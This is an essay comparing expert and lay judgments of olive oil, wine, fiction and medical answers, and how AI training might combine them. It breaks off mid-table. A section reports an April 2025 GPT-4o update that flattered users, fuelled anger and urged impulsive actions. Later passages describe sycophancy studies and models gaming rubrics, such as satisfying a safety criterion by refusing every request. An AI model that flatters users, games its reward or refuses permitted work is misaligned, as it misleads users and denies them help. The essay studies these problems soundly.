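Valli and colleagues say people naturally reject bitterness and pungency because poisonous substances often have these qualities. People may learn to overcome this reaction, as they do with coffee. Exposure could then explain why some groups mind bitterness less, even if it is not why most people dislike it at first.

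How researchers serve the oil also matters. Few people drink olive oil on its own, and *Protein suppresses both bitterness and oleocanthal-elicited pungency of extra virgin olive oil* notes that both sensations can become much weaker in a finished dish. Tasting oils alone may therefore exaggerate how much consumers would dislike an expert's favourite with food. A home-use test with ordinary meals would be fairer. If it also supplied fresh oil for several months, researchers could check whether people who had liked rancid oil changed their minds.

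Even a perfect measure of liking would leave out the health benefits that many of these consumers wanted. In the Davis study, 74% said they used olive oil for its health benefits. Researchers also link the compounds that make an oil bitter and pungent to better health. At least 48% of the participants must have used olive oil for their health while not liking the oils that experts rated highly. For them, the experts' favourite might be the better purchase even if they like it less.

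### Medals and wine drinkers

Hopfer and Heymann (2014), in *Judging wine quality*, also had three groups judge wine, using 27 Californian Cabernet Sauvignons that had competed at the California State Fair. The researchers took the top-scoring, middle and lowest-scoring wine from each of nine regions. Wines Vines Analytics' *How Useful Is a Wine Expert's Opinion?* gives the size of the groups: 15 trained panelists, who scored the wines on 21 sensory terms, and 174 consumers and 28 wine experts, who rated liking and quality.

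Among experts and in every consumer segment, liking correlated highly with the person's own rating of quality. But for some consumers, neither liking nor rated quality correlated with the competition's scores. Every one of the 27 wines also received high quality ratings from some consumers and low ones from others.

People may enjoy wines because they consider them good, or consider them good because they enjoy them. The same people gave both ratings, so the study can't separate these explanations. Either way, asking consumers about "quality" wouldn't have replaced the judges' scores. An AI developer who asks lay users to rate an answer's quality could likewise end up measuring how much they like it.

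*Sensory characterisation and consumer preference segmentation* reports four consumer segments, which Hopfer and Heymann couldn't explain by age, gender, income, wine consumption or expertise. The experts preferred fruit, oak and sweet aromas, and marked wines down for even slight vegetal, chemical, earthy or animal smells. A shop therefore couldn't work out which of these bottles to recommend from knowing that someone is a lay consumer, or even how much they know about wine.

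At a talk, an audience member asked Heymann whether the results meant that consumers shouldn't go to a wine expert to find a wine they would like. She answered, "Absolutely." Her answer goes further than the published result, in which only some consumers' preferences were unrelated to the judges' scores. A medal could still help someone whose tastes resemble the judges'.

In an Australian Wine Research Institute presentation, Francis (2015) similarly concluded that expert quality scores have little relationship with consumer preference. Francis compared quality scores from 64 winemakers with liking scores from 203 consumers for 10 red wines and found a correlation of 0.21, which was not statistically significant. But 10 wines are too few to establish this conclusion. A correlation would have to reach about 0.63 to be significant, and the usual 95% interval around 0.21 runs from about −0.48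 to 0.74, so winemakers and consumers might disagree or might agree fairly well.

*Predicting and improving complex beer flavor through machine learning* used a larger sample, 250 beers, and found a modest correlation of 0.29 between a trained panel's overall appreciation and scores from the review site RateBeer. Both groups were atypical, because the panelists rated how much they appreciated the beers, which Lawless would not ask of them, and the reviewers were mostly enthusiasts who knew which beer they were drinking. Price correlated at 0.49 with the reviewers' scores but only 0.19 with the panel's, so some of the disagreement may come from the reviewers knowing the label.

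Consumers can notice what experts value and still prefer something else. In *Consumers Associate High-Quality (Fine) Wines with Complexity, Persistence, and Unpleasant Emotional Responses*, consumers noticed that two fine wines had a complex smell and a lasting taste, but gave higher overall scores to two wines in an international commercial style. These consumers had already detected the complexity, so teaching them to detect it wouldn't have brought their preferences closer to those of experts.

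### How often wine judges repeat themselves

Comparing consumers with experts assumes that the experts' scores are fairly stable. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested this assumption from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges received a flight of 30 wines, including three samples poured from the same bottle. A consistent judge would give those three samples about the same score, even if other judges scored them differently.

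Between 65 and 70 judges took the test each year. Only about 10% kept their scores for the repeated wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The first figure somewhat understates the judges' consistency, because a one-point change can move a score near a boundary into another medal group. This explains a jump from bronze to gold much less well.

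Random error of this kind weakens the correlation between expert scores and anything else, including consumer liking. If ρ is the correlation between two judges' scores for the same set of wines, the reliability of an average over k judges is:

reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Suppose ρ is 0.3. The average of four judges' scores then has a reliability of 0.63, and the average of 64 judges' scores has 0.96. The highest correlation to expect between such an average and a perfectly measured quantity is the square root of the reliability, which is 0.79 for four judges and 0.98 for 64. So even consumers who shared the judges' taste exactly would seem to disagree a little with a four-judge panel.

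This noise could explain part of the mismatch in the Cabernet study, since some of its top-scoring wines may have been lucky, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. The 28 experts, tasting separately, gave quality ratings fairly similar to the competition's, which wouldn't happen if the medals were mostly random. Noise at this level also wouldn't reduce a strong correlation to zero. It explains even less of Francis's result, because averaging 64 winemakers' ratings removes most of the random error.

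Hodgson's findings apply to experts who give an overall quality score without a panel's training. They don't show that descriptive panels are unreliable, because those panels answer narrower questions and work under different conditions. *UC Cooperative Extension sensory analysis panel* (Vossen and Kicenik Devarenne, 2011) describes an olive oil panel that accepted 46 of 217 applicants. Calibrating its tasters took several years, and to earn official recognition the panel had to rate the same five oils as panels in other countries. The International Olive Council recommends at most four oils per session, while Hodgson's flights had 30 wines.

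Training doesn't guarantee good measurements. Critics complained that panels using the International Olive Council's original method gave inconsistent assessments, and in 1992 the Council decided to revise it. But experts can be good at measuring attributes. In *Basic In-Mouth Attribute Evaluation*, a trained panel and a group of wine experts each reached consensus on the same red wines, and their astringency ratings were very similar. The experts were better at telling the wines apart on the other attributes, where the differences were small. An expert whose quality scores are erratic may therefore still be a useful judge of a single property.

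AI developers could copy Hodgson's test cheaply by placing the same answer in an expert's batch three times, far enough apart that the expert is unlikely to remember it. The spread of the three scores would show how much two experts could disagree by chance.

### Agreement about faults

Experts and consumers seem to agree more about what makes a product bad than about what makes it good. In *Check-All-That-Apply (CATA) Test to Investigate the Consumers' Perception of Olive Oil*, consumers ticked the words that described each oil and rated how much they liked it. Words for defects, such as "fusty" and "soapy", generally went with lower ratings, as an expert would expect. "Green fruity" went with higher ratings for extra virgin oils, but "bitter" and "pungent" went with lower ratings.

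Wine shows a similar pattern. A 2015 study cited in *Sensory characterisation and consumer preference segmentation* found that experts and consumers judged quality very differently, with experts valuing fruity wines more and consumers preferring oaky reds. Yet both groups tended to mark wines down for the same unpleasant traits. Hodgson's judges were likewise more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

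The Californians who enjoyed rancid oil are an exception, so consumers' acceptance doesn't prove that a product has no faults. They may have come to regard the fault as normal. *Chemesthetic Perception in Extra Virgin Olive Oil and Olive Ripening Stage* also describes the reverse mistake, in which consumers take the throat sting of a fresh oil for a defect. A producer who relied only on consumers' complaints could remove a sign of freshness and leave the rancidity.

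## Where experts and lay users part over AI output

The closest AI counterpart to the olive oil study is an experiment in which experts and ordinary readers judged the same fiction. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short passages by trained writers with passages by AI models. The experts were 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, and nearly all had a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) or were studying for one. The 516 general readers came from the United States and Britain and had college degrees but no special training in writing. The experts made 1,440 of the 10,920 judgments.

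### Imitations of 50 authors

Each passage imitated one of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Kazuo Ishiguro. The writers received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a summary of a passage from one of the author's books. They wrote their own version of that passage in up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. Readers saw one human and one AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the version closer to its style.

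The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 living authors, making a separate model for each at a median cost of $81. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o summarize each one, and trained the model to turn the summary back into the author's words. They left the passages that the writers had to imitate out of the training data.

| Question | Readers | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Prompted AI: share of choices | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Fine-tuned AI: share of choices |
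|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | Experts | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Which is better written? | General readers | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Experts | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | General readers | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

The odds ratios make the choices look more lopsided than they were. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and the human passage's odds are (1 − p) / p. Dividing the first by the second gives:

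odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that experts chose the AI passage about 26.5% of the time, since 0.265 / 0.735 is 0.36, and 0.36 squared is 0.13. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the experts' preferences as six- to eightfold, but on quality the experts chose the human passage a little under three times as often as the AI one. (The table's shares for prompted AI come from this formula. The paper gives the shares for fine-tuned AI, and they fit the formula too.)

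With prompted models, experts and general readers disagreed about whether the human or AI writing was better. Fine-tuning moved both groups towards the AI writing, experts more than general readers. The two conditions aren't perfectly comparable, because the prompted one covers 50 authors and three models and the fine-tuned one covers 30 authors and one model. Each fine-tuned version of that model wrote only one passage, which the researchers paired with three human ones, so the fine-tuning results rest on 30 AI passages. But the AI's share of the quality votes rose for 24 of the 30 authors who appeared in both conditions, so the choice of authors probably doesn't explain the change.

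The experts seem to have disliked habits of AI prose that general readers either missed or didn't mind. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted passages, experts voted less often for those with higher detection scores, while general readers' votes varied much less with the score. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link between detection and the experts' choices. Adding two other measures of style raised that to only about a quarter, so most of what put the experts off remains unidentified.

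The same 28 experts had written the human passages, although none judged their own. They may have favoured prose that followed the rules they had all learned. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because they preferred the fine-tuned AI's writing to their colleagues'. The models date from 2024, and experts may respond differently to newer ones, even those that haven't been fine-tuned.

### A majority without much agreement

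General readers hardly agreed with one another about which passage was better written. Their kappa was 0.08 for the prompted passages and 0.12 for the fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 for the experts. At 0.08, two general readers would choose the same passage from a pair only about 55% of the time. Their overall preference for the AI was still clear because they cast 2,850 votes on the quality of the prompted passages.

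Chakrabarty and colleagues expected low agreement because ordinary readers have diverse tastes. Careless reading would also produce a low kappa, though the researchers excluded people who rushed or who used AI to write their explanations. A repeat test like Hodgson's would help separate the two causes, because readers with unusual tastes should repeat their choices more often than readers who are guessing.

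Despite the low agreement, a reward model trained on thousands of the general readers' votes would probably score the prompted models' prose above the trained writers'. The same preference appeared in a blind quiz by *The New York Times* that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite. Of more than 86,000 participants, 54% preferred the AI text, although people who choose to take such a quiz may not be typical readers.

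### How readers explained their choices

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) examined the reasons that the 28 experts and 131 general readers gave. General readers most often praised a passage because it flowed well, was organized or was easy to follow. They sometimes called a passage moving or beautiful but seldom explained why. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words compared with 79, and more often pointed to particular lines. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and the sentence structure, and they marked passages down for explaining too much. This fits what Marco and colleagues found when they derived reader groups from text features, which was that readability mattered more to most lay readers.

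Sometimes an expert and a general reader noticed the same feature but valued it differently, as people did with bitterness in olive oil. One passage was written in the slang of a man who spends his life online. An expert praised its distinctive voice and said the slang made the character believable. A general reader found the conversational style hard to follow and preferred the plainer version.

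Another general reader complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for very long sentences. The complaint is a fair reason to call a passage badly written, but if readers are asked which passage sounds more like Wallace, it penalizes the imitation for matching his style. A developer who collects votes on writing "in the style of" an author therefore has to tell people whether to judge the likeness or their own enjoyment.

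The explanations may not show exactly how readers made their choices. Experts were used to criticizing prose in detail, so they may simply have been better at explaining a reaction that general readers shared. Some experts also came to doubt their own criteria. Weeks after the judging, once they had learned which passages were AI-written, 21 experts discussed their choices in interviews. One admitted to "looking primarily for just readability", the quality general readers had cited most.

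Chakrabarty and Dhillon decided each pair by majority vote, with three experts or five general readers per pair. Experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of the prompted pairs, and general readers did so in 44.0%. After fine-tuning, experts preferred the AI passage in 62.2% of pairs and general readers in 68.9%. The difference between the groups was no longer significant, which Chakrabarty and Dhillon take as a sign that even trained writers can't tell fine-tuned AI prose from human prose. That conclusion is too strong, because a reader can prefer a passage and still recognize that an AI wrote it. Also, with only 90 pairs, the gap would have had to reach about 14 percentage points to be significant. The analysis with 516 general readers did find a significant gap, with general readers giving the AI 70% of their quality votes and experts giving it 58%.

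Some developers' rankings now rely on professional writers. Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* ranks models on creative, business and everyday writing, using more than 5,000 blind comparisons by screenwriters, poets, copyeditors and others. Surge AI argues that casual voters on public leaderboards decide within seconds and reward impressive-looking prose. In its example, voters miss that a character who sat down in a diner booth later falls out of a chair. The argument is plausible, but Surge AI has a financial interest in promoting expert judgment, since it sells expert labelling and recruited the judges from its own platform.

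### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how, in April 2025, the company had to decide whether to trust encouraging results from users or vague warnings from its own testers. It released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

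OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

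An invented example shows how a new signal can do this without altering the old one. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is:

total = main signal + w × user feedback

At a weight w of 0.25, the frank answer scores 0.925 and the flattering answer 0.825. The two tie at a weight of 0.5, and any higher weight trains the model to flatter. At a weight of 1, for example, the flattering answer scores 1.5 and the frank one 1.3. OpenAI hasn't shown that its update worked exactly like this. It called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results for a version trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed.

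Before the release, OpenAI's tests on fixed datasets generally looked good. The company then ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new model. Their thumbs ratings, choices between answers and use of ChatGPT suggested that they liked the update. Some of the company's expert testers, however, thought the model "felt" slightly off, and others worried more about its changed tone and style. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, and nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing.

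These testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's written standard for how models should behave. They were more like official food graders than a trained panel, because they judged the model against a house standard without a shared scale for each attribute. A panel leader would probably have noticed that the score sheet had no line for flattery. Testers who sensed flattery may have reported it as a problem of tone, much as panelists who had only a sweetness scale recorded an aroma as sweetness. This is an inference, and some testers may have been reacting to something else.

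OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as the wrong call. The decision is understandable, since a few testers' unease looks like weak evidence beside measurements from real users. People may well have liked the model in the short run, as the A/B test indicated, but OpenAI's mistake was to treat this as evidence that the model was behaving well. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

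User feedback was among the signals OpenAI monitored in the two days after release, before it decided to withdraw the update, so the episode does not simply show that the experts were right and the users were wrong. The small test group and the wider public may have reacted differently, or people may have tired of the flattery as they saw more of it.

OpenAI said it would block a release over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an optional trial phase in which users could give direct feedback. It also said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight in how it used feedback.

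### Do people rate flattery higher?

OpenAI's A/B test compared whole models, so it couldn't show that users liked the flattery itself. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, varied the flattery in three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being on the side of a dispute that Reddit users had judged to be wrong, then read a reply that either supported them or agreed with Reddit. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a supportive or a less supportive chatbot.

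In all three experiments, people rated the supportive replies as better, trusted their source more and were more willing to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered two of the experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that quality ratings were about 9% higher for the supportive replies in each. In the live conversations, this was roughly half a point on a seven-point scale.

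The replies had larger effects on how people saw the dispute. Participants who received support felt 62% and 43% more in the right in the imagined disputes, and 25% more in the live conversations. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the live conversations. A warmer or more neutral style made no significant difference to either outcome, so friendliness alone doesn't explain these effects.

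This is good evidence that people can prefer a reply that makes them less willing to mend a relationship, but weaker evidence that they prefer bad advice. No counsellor or other professional judged which replies were better. In the imagined disputes, the standard was the opinion of other lay people on Reddit, and in the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault. Some participants may have been right to stop blaming themselves.

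The experiments also compared only two levels of support. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to flatter mildly and one to flatter strongly, while the fourth had no special instructions. In an automated test, each version answered factual questions while a simulated user argued for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy issues, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales.

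| Version | Correct after pressure | Respect, compared with the accuracy-first version | Satisfaction, compared with the accuracy-first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mild flattery | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strong flattery | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People liked the accuracy-first version least, but they did not like a more flattering version any better than the normal one. The normal version may already have been agreeable enough. On one set of questions with two possible answers, its answers matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

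The table doesn't show that people preferred wrong answers, because the policy questions had no correct answer and gave participants little chance to see the weakness that the factual test exposed. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder, despite instructions to stay respectful. Naveed and Fain point out that they can't separate dislike of disagreement from dislike of how the model expressed it.

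The accuracy-first version also didn't clearly help people more. In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails, got feedback from one of the four versions and revised their drafts. An AI grader scored the revisions 0.24 to 0.34 points higher on average on a five-point scale, and the final emails didn't differ significantly in quality between versions. But the emails were simple, and honest criticism might have mattered more on a harder task.

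In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) wrote replies to personal and workplace conflicts at five levels of validation: critical, neutral, mildly supportive, flattering and gushing. Among 1,003 respondents, trust and perceived competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or mildly supportive ones, then fell as the replies became flattering. Perceived warmth generally peaked at mild support, but in personal relationship conflicts it rose again for the gushing replies.

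These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues if people have an ideal point for support. Someone may prefer a supportive reply to one that blames them, yet distrust a reply that glorifies everything they did. Cheng and colleagues had matched their supportive chatbot to the behaviour of commercial models, so it was probably well short of gushing. Two levels of support are too few to locate a peak in preference, just as two products are too few to locate one on a preference map.

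Yu and Rau's study design may have contributed to the fall. Their respondents also rated statements such as "This AI assistant is just telling me what I wanted to hear", which could have made them look for flattery and mark it down. Each respondent read several replies, so a gushing one would stand out more than it does to a user who sees only one. A fairer test of how much people like a reply in ordinary use would show each person one reply and ask only for an overall rating.

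### Medical answers that patients and doctors judged

The flattery experiments compare users' ratings with what happened afterwards, or with a separate test of accuracy. Medical researchers can ask professionals to judge the same replies, and the patients aren't always the more generous group. In the study by Bai and colleagues, oncologists found the chatbot more empathetic than physicians on treatment decisions and rated nearly all its replies on them as complete. The 20 patients trusted those replies much less than the physicians' own:

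| Type of message | Patients' rating | Physicians' replies | Chatbot's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| General patient education | At least moderately complete | 84.3% | 94.8% |
| General patient education | At least moderately trustworthy | 77.5% | 77.6% |
| Treatment decisions | At least moderately complete | 88.1% | 64.7% |
| Treatment decisions | At least moderately trustworthy | 93.3% | 50.7% |

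For general education, neither completeness nor trust differed significantly between the two sources. The chatbot received fewer low ratings for completeness, but about a third of ratings for each source were in the top two categories. The patients therefore judged the chatbot very differently when it explained a disease than when it advised on treatment. A hospital that asked only the oncologists could have introduced the chatbot for treatment questions and then found that patients didn't trust it. The study can't show how common this reaction is, because thousands of ratings came from only 20 people.

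Afolabi and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which physicians distinguished between three AI models and laypeople hardly did. The physicians rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and conveying the right degree of urgency, and lowest for potential harm. Invented facts weren't the main reason for the physicians' distinctions, since they flagged a fabrication in none of 150 ratings for ChatGPT or Gemini and in only one for Claude.

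The ten laypeople were about 25 on average, and half were studying for a bachelor's degree, so they may have judged differently from older people with long-term illnesses. Most of the physicians were residents, who are still in specialist training. In the ophthalmology study of AMIE, residents favoured the AI far more often than senior doctors did, so senior doctors might have given different ratings here too.

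Literature reviews describe similar tensions. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026) found that patients often appreciated the extra detail in AI answers. In several of the studies it covers, clinicians who checked that detail for accuracy and safety found occasional inaccuracies but generally no major harmful errors. According to *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (2026), replies rated higher for empathy sometimes agreed less with the scientific consensus and had more potential for harm. A developer who rewarded only empathy could therefore make medical answers less safe while making them more comforting.

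People with different levels of expertise can also agree almost completely. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the beginner, advanced and expert evaluators preferred the physician's answer to ChatGPT's for 69, 68 and 70 of the 70 medication questions respectively. The beginner may have had some medical training, so this is better evidence about levels of expertise than about differences between doctors and patients. The physiotherapists and survey participants in the study by Schulz and colleagues also mostly agreed, but they preferred ChatGPT's answer.

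The three evaluators probably agreed because the physicians' answers were so much better. Each found far fewer errors in the physicians' answers than in the chatbot's, so they could make the same choice without finding the same errors. But a large difference in quality doesn't guarantee agreement, since the cancer patients saw a large difference where the oncologists saw little wrong with the chatbot.

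Even unanimous votes can hide mistakes. The expert chose the physician's answer every time but found factual errors in 12 of the 70.

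## How a training pipeline can combine the two

When experts and users prefer different answers, whose judgment should train the model depends on why they disagree. Some patients prefer a short medical answer because they have little time, which is a taste the developer can respect. Others prefer it because they don't know what it leaves out, and they might change their minds if told.

### Why experts and users disagree

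The table lists five possible causes. Few studies separate them, so the tests and remedies are inferences from the research on food and AI.

| Cause | Data that would reveal it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| They perceive different things | Both groups score the same attribute, and their scores differ | Define the attribute with reference examples, or record two attributes, such as actual and apparent accuracy |
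| They weight the same things differently | Their attribute scores match, but regressions give different weights | Let users' weights decide matters of taste |
| Users can't check an attribute | Liking changes when users learn what the experts found | Take that attribute from experts |
| They are used to different things | Preferences shift after weeks of use | Run a longer test with regular users |
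| They judge at different times | Ratings change once users see the outcome | Collect ratings after the outcome |

If users' liking is unrelated to accuracy, they may not care about accuracy or may be unable to judge it. A preference map gives accuracy a weight near zero in both cases.

There is good evidence that many people can't judge medical accuracy. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians sorted AI answers into high and low accuracy. Lay participants then rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as doctors' answers, and often said they would follow the advice. They rated the high-accuracy answers above the doctors', so they may have noticed some of the difference in accuracy. The doctors' answers were also an easy standard to match, since they came from an online forum and some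 were clumsily written.

Knowledge of the subject helps users catch factual errors. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked a sample of 50 chatbot conversations and found 12 answers that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. But a user who knew a lot about Italian comics kept testing the chatbot until it made something up.

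To find out whether users care about an error they can't see, a developer could tell some of them about it. If patients rate their liking for the short answer about a cough at 8, but patients who are told that it omits a warning sign rate it at 5, the omission matters to them and they needed help to notice it. If both groups rate it at 8, they probably don't mind the omission. A third group should be told about a trivial slip instead, because any criticism might lower the rating.

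Citations can mislead even experts, which is a drawback of the seemingly simpler remedy of giving users citations so that they can check answers themselves. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with AI advice, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong accepted correct advice 77% of the time when it had a supporting citation and 34% when it didn't. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice 35% of the time when it had a citation and 92% when it didn't. Answers with and without citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole gap.

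When people give a rating can matter as much as their expertise. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave participants a shopping requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had them ask a chatbot about the available products. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and all participants rated the chatbot again.

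| The chatbot's training used | First rating | Second rating | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings given straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings given after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

If users had given only their first rating, the chatbots would have scored almost the same on how much users liked them. In training, an AI model took the users' place and simulated what happened after each purchase. The simulated outcome didn't depend on what the chatbot had claimed, so false promises no longer improved its rating.

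Shopping suits this method because a screen either has 8K resolution or it doesn't. Medical advice is harder to judge this way. A cough may clear up after bad advice or get worse after good advice, so a single outcome is weak evidence about the answer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) warns that one-off judgments can mislead when consequences come later, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging a course of events by whether the person still endorses it at the end. Waiting won't always expose flattery, though. If a chatbot convinces someone that they were right in a quarrel, they may still endorse its advice a year later.

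If new users come to share the experts' taste after a few months of exposure, lack of familiarity probably explains part of the initial disagreement. But the later preference isn't necessarily better, since people can also get used to rancid olive oil.

### Five rules applied to three answers

Suppose physicians score three answers to the same question for accuracy from 0 to 10, and patients rate how much they like them on the nine-point scale. Answer P gets 9 for accuracy and 5 for liking, Q gets 7 and 7.5, and R gets 4 and 8.5. The rule for combining the two scores determines which answer the developer rewards most.

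| Rule | Calculation | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lay preference alone | R has the highest liking | R |
| Expert score alone | P has the highest accuracy | P |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | P 7, Q 7.25, R 6.25 | Q |
| Weighted sum, 0.2 for accuracy and 0.8 for liking | P 5.8, Q 7.4, R 7.6 | R |
| Expert minimum, then lay preference | R fails a minimum accuracy of 6, and patients like Q more than P | Q |
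| Separate models for segments | Depends on what each segment likes | Can differ between users |

**Lay preference alone** suits attributes that users can judge, such as tone and length. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that preference data should reflect the people who will use the model, but adds that existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters. That is a reason not to rely on lay raters for accuracy, but it matters less for measuring what users like, because the developer wants to know each user's own rating. *Users as Annotators* tries to identify inattentive users from their voting history, but a developer who does this could also discard ratings from attentive users with unusual tastes.

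*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) uses the **expert score alone**, training models on criteria written by experts. In the simplest version, an AI judge checks each criterion, and the reward is the share of criteria the answer meets. Other versions add bonuses for desirable extras and penalties for particular errors. If the criteria cover only accuracy, this method would select P no matter how much patients disliked reading it. An expert could add a readability criterion, but it would reflect the expert's idea of what patients find readable.

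**A weighted sum** lets one quality compensate for another. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, one point of liking is worth four points of accuracy, so R's one-point lead over Q in liking outweighs its three-point deficit in accuracy. If w is the weight on accuracy and 1 − w is the weight on liking, the totals are:

P = 5 + 4w

Q = 7.5 − 0.5w

R = 8.5 − 4.5w

R wins if w is below 0.25, Q wins between 0.25 and about 0.56, and P wins above that. These cutoffs depend on the scales as well as people's values. If the physicians scored accuracy out of 100 and the developer kept the weights at 0.2 and 0.8, P would win with 22 points, followed by Q with 20 and R with 14.8.

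Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Constitutions to Control* that developers can steer a model by changing such weights. They had an AI model turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how Claude should behave, into 329 criteria, and used 89 of them. Each model to be trained scored candidate answers on those criteria and ranked the answers, and a regression on the rankings gave its starting weights. The researchers then changed some of the weights, selected the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and trained the model on those answers.

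A higher weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful. Rewarding conservative arguments more and liberal ones less shifted the models' politics, even on topics that weren't in the training data, but had little effect on harmfulness. The starting weights came from AI feedback, so these experiments don't show which weights users would want.

Like the reweighting of AI judges in *JudgeProfile*, this method keeps an answer's attributes separate from how much each one counts. It can also represent an ideal point. Gaebler and colleagues score "too harsh" and "too soft" as separate criteria for feedback, and a penalty on both pushes the model towards the middle.

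However, training a model on summed criterion scores can make its answers less preferred overall. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model this way for medical consultations, and its rubric score rose. Two AI judges then compared its answers with the untrained model's without seeing the rubric. One preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of pairs, and the other did in nearly all of them. The trained model also wrote four times as much. The method did better for dialogue and writing, where both judges preferred the trained model.

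**An expert minimum followed by lay preference** resembles the official grading of olive oil, which excludes oils with defects from the top grade and lets buyers decide how much bitterness they like. *CARE* (2026) uses a similar formula to stop models from exploiting a rubric:

reward = ordinary score × (1 if the answer passes every hard criterion, otherwise 0)

In the example, the ordinary score would be liking and the hard criterion would be an accuracy of at least 6. R would then get zero, however well liked it was.

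*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) provides some evidence that a pass-or-fail check can work better than adding scores together. It tested rubric judgments both as a way to reject groups of attempted answers and as extra points in the reward. Rejection gave better results on medical questions and paragraph revision. With extra points, the model trained to revise paragraphs stopped revising them. But the rest of the reward came from the model's own certainty about reference answers, so the result might not apply to rewards based on user preferences.

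A developer also has to decide whether the minimum applies to every answer or only to the average. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a general version of the rule, with minimum levels for some objectives and a weighted sum of the others. Suppose the minimum of 6 applied to average accuracy. A chatbot could give Q to two patients out of three and R to the third, for an average accuracy of exactly 6 and an average liking of 7.83, compared with 7.5 if everyone got Q. But a third of the patients would get an answer below the minimum.

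Even a minimum accuracy score for every answer depends on reliable scoring. If measurement error has a standard deviation of one point, an answer with a true accuracy of 5.5 will pass a minimum of 6 about 31% of the time. The rule also gives no credit for accuracy above the minimum, and a chatbot can avoid errors by hardly answering, for example by saying only "Please see a doctor." *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* describes a similar problem, in which a model satisfies a safety criterion by refusing every request. A minimum for accuracy therefore needs to be paired with one for completeness.

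**Separate models for segments** can help when an average hides different tastes. Suppose the patients in the example form two equal groups:

| Answer | Accuracy | First group's liking | Second group's liking | Average liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
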